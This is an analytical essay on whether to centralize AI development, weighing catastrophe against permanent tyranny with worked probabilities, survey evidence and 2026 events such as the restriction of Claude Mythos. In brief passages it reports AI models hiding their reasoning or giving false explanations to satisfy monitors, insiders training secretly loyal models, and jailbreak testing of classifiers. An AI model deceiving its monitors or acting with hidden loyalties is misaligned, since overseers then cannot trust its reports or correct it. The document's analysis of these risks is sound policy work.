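| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime that seems stable to everyone alive may still be very unlikely to last a thousand years, the standard Caplan used in his estimate.

Nobody knows the yearly chance that a tyrannical regime would end. If it is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the regime has about a 45 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, because there is an even chance that it is the durable kind, and a durable regime would probably last that long. Averaging the two rates first, to about 0.5 per cent, would wrongly put that chance at 0.6 per cent. Even if it is only modestly likely that AI could make a regime very durable, that possibility therefore accounts for most of the risk of a very long tyranny.

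In the base example, the 2 and 7 per cent are chances of permanent tyranny. Someone who estimates such figures may really be thinking of any severe abuse of power. Suppose that only one abusive regime in five is permanent, and that Daniel gives a permanent one a weight of 2 and a temporary one a weight of 0.1. His average weight is

(0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.48

This is below the break-even weight of 1. His expected loss is now about 9 if AI is decentralized and 6.4 if it is centralized, so he should centralize, even though he thinks permanent tyranny is just as bad as before. He would switch back to decentralization if more than about 47 per cent of abusive regimes were permanent.

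The share of regimes that are permanent might also differ between the policies. A regime that grew out of a central project might have no strong rivals and so be harder to remove. If half of such regimes were permanent, compared with a fifth under the decentralized option, Daniel's loss from centralizing would rise to about 10.4, and he would again oppose centralizing.

### How much of the catastrophe is permanent

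Catastrophes need the same scrutiny, because most people might survive one and rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the surviving 1 per cent could give rise to the whole of humanity's future.

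Set extinction at 1. If one catastrophe in ten is extinction and the rest cost 0.1 each, the average catastrophe costs

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

If the average catastrophe is 0.19 times as bad as extinction, a permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction is about 2.6 times as bad as the average catastrophe (0.5/0.19). With that weight in the base example, a person should oppose centralizing.

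This casts doubt on how much Ruth and Daniel disagree. Ruth thought tyranny half as bad because people would at least be alive, which suggests that she was comparing it with extinction. Daniel thought it twice as bad because the survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, so he had in mind a catastrophe with survivors. If he meant the average catastrophe, which scores 0.19 on a scale where extinction is 1, he puts tyranny at 0.38. Ruth puts it at 0.5. Daniel may therefore think tyranny less bad than Ruth does, and they could find this out by agreeing on what "catastrophe" means.

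The next table combines the two corrections for two people, one who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction and one who thinks it is twice as bad. Both think a temporary tyranny is a twentieth as bad as a permanent one. In the base example, centralizing is better when w is below 1.

| Assumptions | w if half as bad as extinction | w if twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every regime is permanent and every catastrophe is extinction | 0.5 | 2 |
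| One regime in five is permanent | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| One catastrophe in ten is extinction | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 0.63 | 2.5 |

Either correction alone can reverse a person's choice, but together they roughly cancel. We will set w too low if we consider how often dictatorships fall but treat every catastrophe as the end of humanity, and too high if we consider how well societies rebuild after disasters but assume that every tyranny is permanent.

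### Whose lives count

How bad a temporary disaster is also depends on whether people who do not yet exist count. A reader of Huemer's essay remarked that the value of the long-term future will far outweigh any argument from individual rights, unless one denies that adding more people with good lives makes the world better. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and people who deny it may care mainly about those alive today.

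Someone might count only people now alive and think that a life under tyranny loses half its worth. On that view, a catastrophe that just meets Bostrom's threshold, killing 15 per cent of people, causes a loss of about 0.15 of the total worth of everyone's remaining lives, ignoring the survivors' hardship. The loss is 0.5 under a permanent regime and 0.25 under a temporary one that covers half of the average person's remaining life. If one catastrophe in ten is extinction and one regime in five is permanent, the average loss is about 0.24 from catastrophe and 0.3 from tyranny, so w is about 1.3.

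For someone who counts all of Huemer's 100 trillion future lives, temporary disasters matter very little. The 1.2 billion deaths at the threshold are about 0.001 per cent of those lives, and a thousand-year tyranny covers only 0.1 per cent of a million-year future. The average loss from a catastrophe is then 0.1, almost all from the one in ten that is extinction. The average loss from a tyranny is also 0.1, a fifth of 0.5, so w is 1. These figures assume that the survivors recover fully and that the temporary tyrannies are dark ages in Ord's sense.

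Counting future people lowers the estimated harm of both tyranny and catastrophe and changes w only a little here, but it makes w far more sensitive to the share of catastrophes that end in extinction.

| Share of catastrophes that are extinction | w, counting people now alive | w, counting all future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Someone concerned for future generations could therefore have reason to fear either disaster more, depending on what share of catastrophes would cause extinction. In the base example, that person should centralize if half of them would, and strongly oppose centralizing if only one in a hundred would.

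### Surveys

No one appears to have published a survey of how people compare human extinction with a lasting dictatorship. The nearest evidence comes from British and American polls during the Cold War crises over Berlin, which had opposite results. Time reported a British Gallup poll in which people were asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Of those polled, 31 per cent chose "Red", 21 per cent preferred nuclear war, and 48 per cent refused to answer. In a 1961 poll in the United States, 82 per cent preferred nuclear war to communism, according to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit on civil defence.

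The exhibit does not include the pollster's name or the wording, so the gap may partly reflect different questions. Expectations of survival may also have affected the answers, since only 3 per cent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Neither poll specified that the war would kill everyone or that communist rule would never end. Time called the British question "loaded", and nearly half refused to answer it, so the poll is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole.

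A later poll shows how easily people give flippant answers to such questions. In 2016 the University of Massachusetts Lowell offered young Americans alternatives to a Clinton or Trump presidency. The Week's *23 percent of millennials would rather die in a meteor strike* reported that 39 per cent would rather have Barack Obama appoint himself president for life, and 23 per cent would rather have a giant meteor strike. The pollsters took this as a sign of disgust with the election rather than a wish for the end of the world.

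Expert surveys can hide this comparison by combining the two outcomes in one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents could give the same answer whether they thought disempowerment was far worse than extinction or far better.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's question to study how bad people think extinction is compared with a disaster that leaves survivors. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between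 the second and third.

| Version of the question | Share who saw the greater difference between 80% and 100% dead |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 23% |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity has a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% |

A survey of Americans found lower shares but a similar pattern, with 19 per cent in the standard version and 67 per cent when survival led to a happy future. Among Oxford students, the shares were 37 and 77 per cent.

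In the standard version, people who see a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead than between 80 per cent dead and extinction must think that the deaths of 80 per cent are more than half as bad as extinction. If one catastrophe in ten is extinction and the others kill 80 per cent, they must also think the average catastrophe more than 0.55 times as bad as extinction. For a tyranny half as bad as extinction, w is then below about 0.9, compared with 2.6 when each of the other catastrophes is only 0.1 times as bad as extinction. Most of the British participants who thought tyranny half as bad as extinction should therefore centralize in the base example, provided that the tyranny is permanent.

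The happy-future version suggests that people also care about the kind of future that follows survival. In a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that participants who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. People told to expect endless tyranny might therefore think extinction less bad, as the formula w = 1 − x implies, but the experiments did not include such a future.

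Some people do not think extinction is bad. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 66 to 70 per cent of participants called extinction within 100 years bad, 7 to 9 per cent called it good, and the rest said it was neither. For someone who really thinks extinction is neutral, no finite w can express how much worse a cruel tyranny would be.

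Coleman and colleagues also tested whether changing how people think about severity changes their priorities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, which was meant to make the scale of extinction clearer. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But the two groups set nearly the same priorities when they divided resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education. A survey of people's severity weights might therefore be a poor guide to the AI policies they would support.

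## How much centralizing changes each probability

Ruth and Daniel accept the same four probabilities, but nobody has measured any of them. In the base example, centralizing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 8 to 3 per cent and raises the chance of tyranny from 2 to 7 per cent. The real changes could be much smaller, and one could go in the opposite direction. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tries to work out the direction of each change by examining how a merger would affect racing between developers, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

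Forethought compares one Western project with several, which is a narrower choice than the one Ruth and Daniel face. Several projects could still keep their weights secret. Merging a few closed projects would probably remove less catastrophe risk than centralizing AI in a world where anyone can download a capable model.

### Racing

Developers who fear that a competitor will overtake them spend less time on safety. Forethought expects racing to increase the risks of proliferation, coups and AI escaping control, because guarding against each takes time and money.

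There is some evidence of this pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic believes companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. After Anthropic refused some military uses of its AI, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). If there were only one project, no rival could undercut its refusal, but a project with close ties to the government would also be less likely to refuse.

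A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than it might seem. Teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate projects without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

Forethought can't tell whether a merger would ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power could speed up American development. That might reduce racing, because a country with a large lead can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous and still stay ahead. But China might merge its own projects, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project, and leaders who had justified it by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to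 pause.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fiercer race means centralizing cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 8 to 6 per cent. The break-even weight falls from 1 to

w* = (8 − 6) / (7 − 2) = 0.4

Ruth's weight of 0.5 is now above w*, so she joins Daniel in preferring the decentralized option. Her expected loss is 9 if AI is decentralized and 9.5 if it is centralized.

This calculation leaves the chance of tyranny at 7 per cent, but that figure should change too if Forethought is right that racing also makes coups more likely. The next table, also illustrative, changes both probabilities under the centralized option and keeps the decentralized ones at 8 and 2 per cent.

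| Effect of centralizing on the race | Catastrophe if centralized | Tyranny if centralized | w* | Who centralizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eases it | 2% | 4% | 3 | Both |
| As in the base example | 3% | 7% | 1 | Ruth only |
| Intensifies it | 5% | 9.5% | 0.4 | Neither |

China's response could therefore matter more than the difference between Ruth's and Daniel's values. Someone who thinks easing and intensifying are equally likely should average the probabilities, which gives 3.5 per cent for catastrophe, 6.75 per cent for tyranny and a w* of about 0.95. Averaging the two break-even weights instead gives 1.7, which would wrongly lead someone with a weight of 1.5 to centralize.

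### Theft of model weights

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on them, and the government would probably give it the best protection available. But it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought warns that it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. If the project grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than several smaller projects put together. The government could also protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

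Forethought therefore finds the overall effect on theft unclear. It expects better security to stop most criminals and weaker states, but China has far more resources and would have a stronger motive than before, so it might still succeed. So centralizing is more likely to reduce proliferation than to keep the weights from China.

Suppose the 3 per cent chance of catastrophe under centralized control assumes that the weights are secure, and that if they were stolen and published the chance would return to 8 per cent. If the chance of such a theft is 10 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 3.5 per cent and w* falls only to 0.9. Ruth would still prefer to centralize unless the chance of theft reached 50 per cent.

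### Concentration of power

Forethought is more confident about the direction of this effect. A single project would concentrate power more, though perhaps only slightly more if it were well designed. One danger is that an insider could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, with no rival experts to expose it.

A single project could have checks and balances, and could let private companies sell access to its models. Forethought considers these measures weaker than competition because they depend on policy. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals, but a project without rivals can change its policy and survive. Forethought had seen no plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

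The size of the increase also depends on how concentrated power would become without a merger. Rising costs might leave only a few developers, or one developer might use AI to speed up its research and leave the rest behind. Forethought doubts that either makes a single project inevitable. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and a market in which revenue is more than twice the cost of training can support a second developer. The government could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. If such measures lowered the chance of tyranny under the decentralized option from 2 to 1 per cent, w* would fall to 5/6, or about 0.83.

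### A tentative verdict

Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad, and says nobody should be very confident it would be good. Its best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It expects the race with China to intensify, and thinks the government could make several projects safe enough through regulation and better security. In the model, this means centralizing reduces catastrophe risk slightly and increases tyranny risk a lot, so w* is low.

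Forethought published this in December 2024 as a rough research note and listed ways it could be wrong. One was that the danger from AI takeover or world-ending technology might outweigh the danger from concentrated power. Forethought doubted this but had not modelled the trade-off. It also put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping control below 10 per cent, lower than many other people do. Forethought didn't state how heavily it weighted the severity of each outcome, so readers can't tell how much its conclusion depends on its view of the facts and how much on how bad it thinks dictatorship would be.

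Forethought is more confident that the quality of a project matters more than the number of projects. In the illustration below, each policy has a well-run and a badly run version. If the two versions are equally likely, the averages match the base example.

| Version | Catastrophe | Tyranny | Ruth's loss | Daniel's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, well run | 2% | 3% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Centralized, badly run | 4% | 11% | 9.5 | 26 |
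| Decentralized, well run | 5% | 1% | 5.5 | 7 |
| Decentralized, badly run | 11% | 3% | 12.5 | 17 |

Ruth and Daniel would each rather have the other's policy run well than their own run badly. But a government rarely has to choose between those two. Forethought points out that if one policy could be run well, the other probably could too, since both depend on a competent US government. With these numbers, Ruth centralizes and Daniel decentralizes whether or not the government is competent, but both gain more from making it competent than from getting the policy they prefer.

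### When one disaster leads to the other

The basic model treats catastrophe and tyranny as mutually exclusive. In reality, frightened survivors of a pandemic might accept emergency rule that never ends. Suppose a quarter of catastrophes lead to permanent tyranny in this way, in addition to the tyrannies already counted. The chance of tyranny becomes 2 + 8/4, or 4 per cent, if AI is decentralized and 7 + 3/4, or 7.75 per cent, if it is centralized. The break-even weight rises to

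w* = (8 − 3) / (7.75 − 4) ≈ 1.33

Preventing catastrophes now also prevents some tyrannies, so centralizing looks better. Someone with a weight of 1.2 would switch to supporting it, though Daniel would not. More generally, if s is the share of catastrophes that lead to tyranny,

w* = (p_D − p_C) / [(q_C − q_D) − s(p_D − p_C)]

In the base example, this equals 1/(1 − s). Daniel has no preference between the policies when s is 1/2 and supports centralizing when s is higher. Bostrom's argument that an early project could pre-empt a more dangerous one built in a crisis has a similar effect on w*.

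The link between catastrophe and tyranny matters much less if centralizing prevents few catastrophes. Suppose the fiercer race leaves the chance of catastrophe at 6 per cent. If a quarter of catastrophes lead to tyranny, w* rises only from 0.4 to about 0.44, and Ruth still prefers the decentralized option.

The formula also assumes that the two losses can be added, so a catastrophe followed by tyranny counts as a loss of 1 + w. This is reasonable if the catastrophe kills a billion people and the regime then ruins the lives of everyone else. But a person might count only the worse of the two losses, perhaps because either would destroy nearly everything they value about the future. In that case w* stays at 1 whatever the value of s.

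Tyranny could also cause catastrophe, for example if a ruler facing defeat released a pathogen. If a tenth of tyrannies ended in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 8.2 per cent under the decentralized option and 3.7 per cent under the centralized one, and w* would be 0.9.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 developers began to centralize AI on a small scale by restricting their most capable models. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and more than 40 other organizations received access. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It expected that it would "not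 be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison 2026).

The restriction could prevent misuse only if Mythos gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from exploiting one, because an attacker has to do both. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

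Mythos's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But partners were also spending much more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that developers had already examined with other AI tools.

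Some security practitioners also doubted that access to such a model would immediately enable new kinds of attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Epoch AI still concluded that if Mythos-level abilities became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

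*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organizations. This is evidence that the defenders used their time well, but nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### How long the restriction lasted

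On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model. Only vetted partners received Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal "jailbreak", a way to defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and Fable also share an underlying model.

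Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer runs the model, so the protection lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable one. In July, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which fits later estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three simulated networks for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had published the model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview.

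Open-weight models can already turn such skills into practical attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

A seven-month delay helps, but much less than the five-point reduction in the base example. If the 8 per cent chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over ten years, removing all the risk for seven months lowers the total by about half a percentage point. If doing so added five points of tyranny risk, w* would be about 0.1, and both Ruth and Daniel would refuse. A brief restriction by one of several companies probably adds far less. If it added 0.2 points, w* would be about 2.3, and both should accept it. The benefit would be larger if repairs made during the delay also reduced later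 risk.

All of this evidence concerns hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI cautions that its July results do not support conclusions about other abilities. A pathogen is a more plausible cause of a disaster on Bostrom's scale than a cyberattack, so how quickly open models catch up in biology matters more for the probability of catastrophe.

### Who controlled access

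The restriction let Anthropic decide which companies could check their software with its best model. The US government soon showed that it could override such decisions. Its 12 June order against foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order prevented very little misuse. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, although government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic trained a better classifier,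 and public access returned the next day.

This shows that a government can cut off access to a leading model within hours and may restore it within weeks. Other companies were still selling capable models, so Anthropic had a strong reason to get its products back on sale. A single project would lack that competitive pressure, so the quick end of the 2026 restrictions is weak evidence that a central project would lift its own restrictions.

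### Models that never leave the company

The most capable models may now stay inside the companies that build them. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported on Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company had no plans to release it. By November, when Mills reported on the debate over internal-only models, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One unreleased model helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

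Keeping such models internal denies them to terrorists, unless someone steals them. It also gives a few companies tools that nobody else has, without a law, a vote or a public decision to centralize. Outsiders who could have used a public model to check a company's claims would fall further behind. Some staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

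Loss of control is a danger under this policy too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Mills's sources described models that hide their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

We can't learn much about the chance of permanent tyranny from any of these events. Suppose the chance is 7 per cent over a century, spread evenly. Then the chance of getting through eight months without it is about 99.95 per cent. If the chance over the century is only 2 per cent, the eight-month figure is 99.99 per cent. Eight months without tyranny are almost equally likely in both cases, so they give almost no reason to prefer either estimate. The same is true of eight months without a proliferation catastrophe.

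### Do people really share the probabilities?

With so little evidence, people are unlikely to arrive at the same four numbers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to study where arguments about AI risk diverge. They had several AI models break each guest's reasoning into premises and label them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the "roots", meaning disagreements that did not follow from any other.

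On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments reached incompatible conclusions. The roots of these disagreements were mostly about how AI would develop and what it would cause:

| Type of root disagreement | Average share |
|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they could want very different policies even if they gave each outcome the same severity weight. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks AI will keep modifying itself and that there may be no second chance after a failure.

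The study suggests that Ruth and Daniel's complete agreement about the facts is unusual. It doesn't show that differences in w are rare in disputes about centralizing, because the guests were mostly arguing about whether AI is dangerous. Two people can agree that extinction is unacceptable without discussing whether permanent tyranny would be better or worse. The study's comparison of arguments about jobs is closer to that question. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and what society owes to the people who lose out.

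Values are also harder to detect in speech than forecasts. Speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, compared with about 5 per cent of their forecasts. The AI models filled these gaps on the assumption that each speaker meant the argument to be coherent. But a speaker can coherently oppose centralization either by giving tyranny a high severity weight or by thinking it likely, so coherence alone cannot show which view the speaker holds. Koçak and colleagues reply that an earlier project, in which opposing experts talked directly for months, also traced their disagreements mainly to forecasts and causal models.

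### How an estimate can hide a value

People who have already chosen a policy may adjust their probabilities to support it, often without noticing. Daniel's horror of tyranny might make stories about coups seem more convincing to him, so that he puts the chance of tyranny under centralized control at 15 per cent instead of 7. Ruth might dismiss the same stories and put it at 4 per cent.

They also have tactical reasons to state such figures. Ruth supports centralizing and would oppose it only if the chance were above 12 per cent. Daniel opposes it and would support it only if the chance were below 4.5 per cent. To persuade the other, each has to argue for a figure beyond the other's limit. Listeners will think they disagree about a fact, but neither would change policy if an inquiry established that the chance was 7 per cent.

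A useful test is to ask each person what figure would change their mind, and then ask them to assume that figure is correct. If Daniel says he would centralize at 4 per cent but raises a new objection when asked to assume it, his original estimate was probably not his real reason. The new objection may still be a good one. He might value the ordinary benefits of wide access, or think it wrong for anyone to hold so much power.

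An extreme estimate does not by itself prove bias. Someone may oppose centralizing because they studied the history of coups and concluded that the risk was high, and outsiders rarely know whether the estimate or the opinion came first.

### Asking for probabilities and weights separately

An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking for the probabilities before mentioning any policy choice. The questions should fix a period, define each disaster, and describe each arrangement concretely, such as "one licensed project whose weights nobody else may hold". For each arrangement, the person gives the chance of catastrophe alone, tyranny alone, both, and neither. The four answers must add up to 100 per cent, and asking about "both" shows how far the person thinks the disasters are linked.

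It also helps if the interviewer breaks a large question into smaller ones. To estimate the chance of tyranny under centralized control, the interviewer can ask how likely someone is to try to seize power, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how likely the resulting regime is to last. Two people whose overall estimates differ may find that they disagree about only one step.

It could take a century to learn whose estimates were best, but forecasters can also answer questions that will be settled soon, such as when an open-weight model will match a particular restricted one, or whether a government will lift an emergency order by a given date. Comparing their answers with what happened would expose people whose forecasts consistently favour their preferred policy, though a good record would not prove that someone's estimate of permanent tyranny was right.

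To measure the severity weight, the interviewer needs separate questions with fixed probabilities, as in Baccelli's method, and can check each answer by reversing the question. If Daniel's weight is 2, he should think a 10 per cent chance of tyranny is as bad as a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If he instead answers 12 per cent for catastrophe, the reversed question implies a weight of 1.2, and his values are less settled than a single number suggests. The interviewer should also ask how bad both disasters together would be, since w* depends on whether the two losses are additive.

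The interviewer can then calculate which policy the answers favour and compare it with the one the person supports. Suppose someone gives the four probabilities of the base example and a weight of 0.5, but opposes centralizing. These are Ruth's numbers, which favour centralizing by 2.5 hundredths of a catastrophe. The calculation may omit a consideration worth at least that much to the person, such as the ordinary benefits of access or an objection to unaccountable power, or the person may not believe the probabilities they gave.
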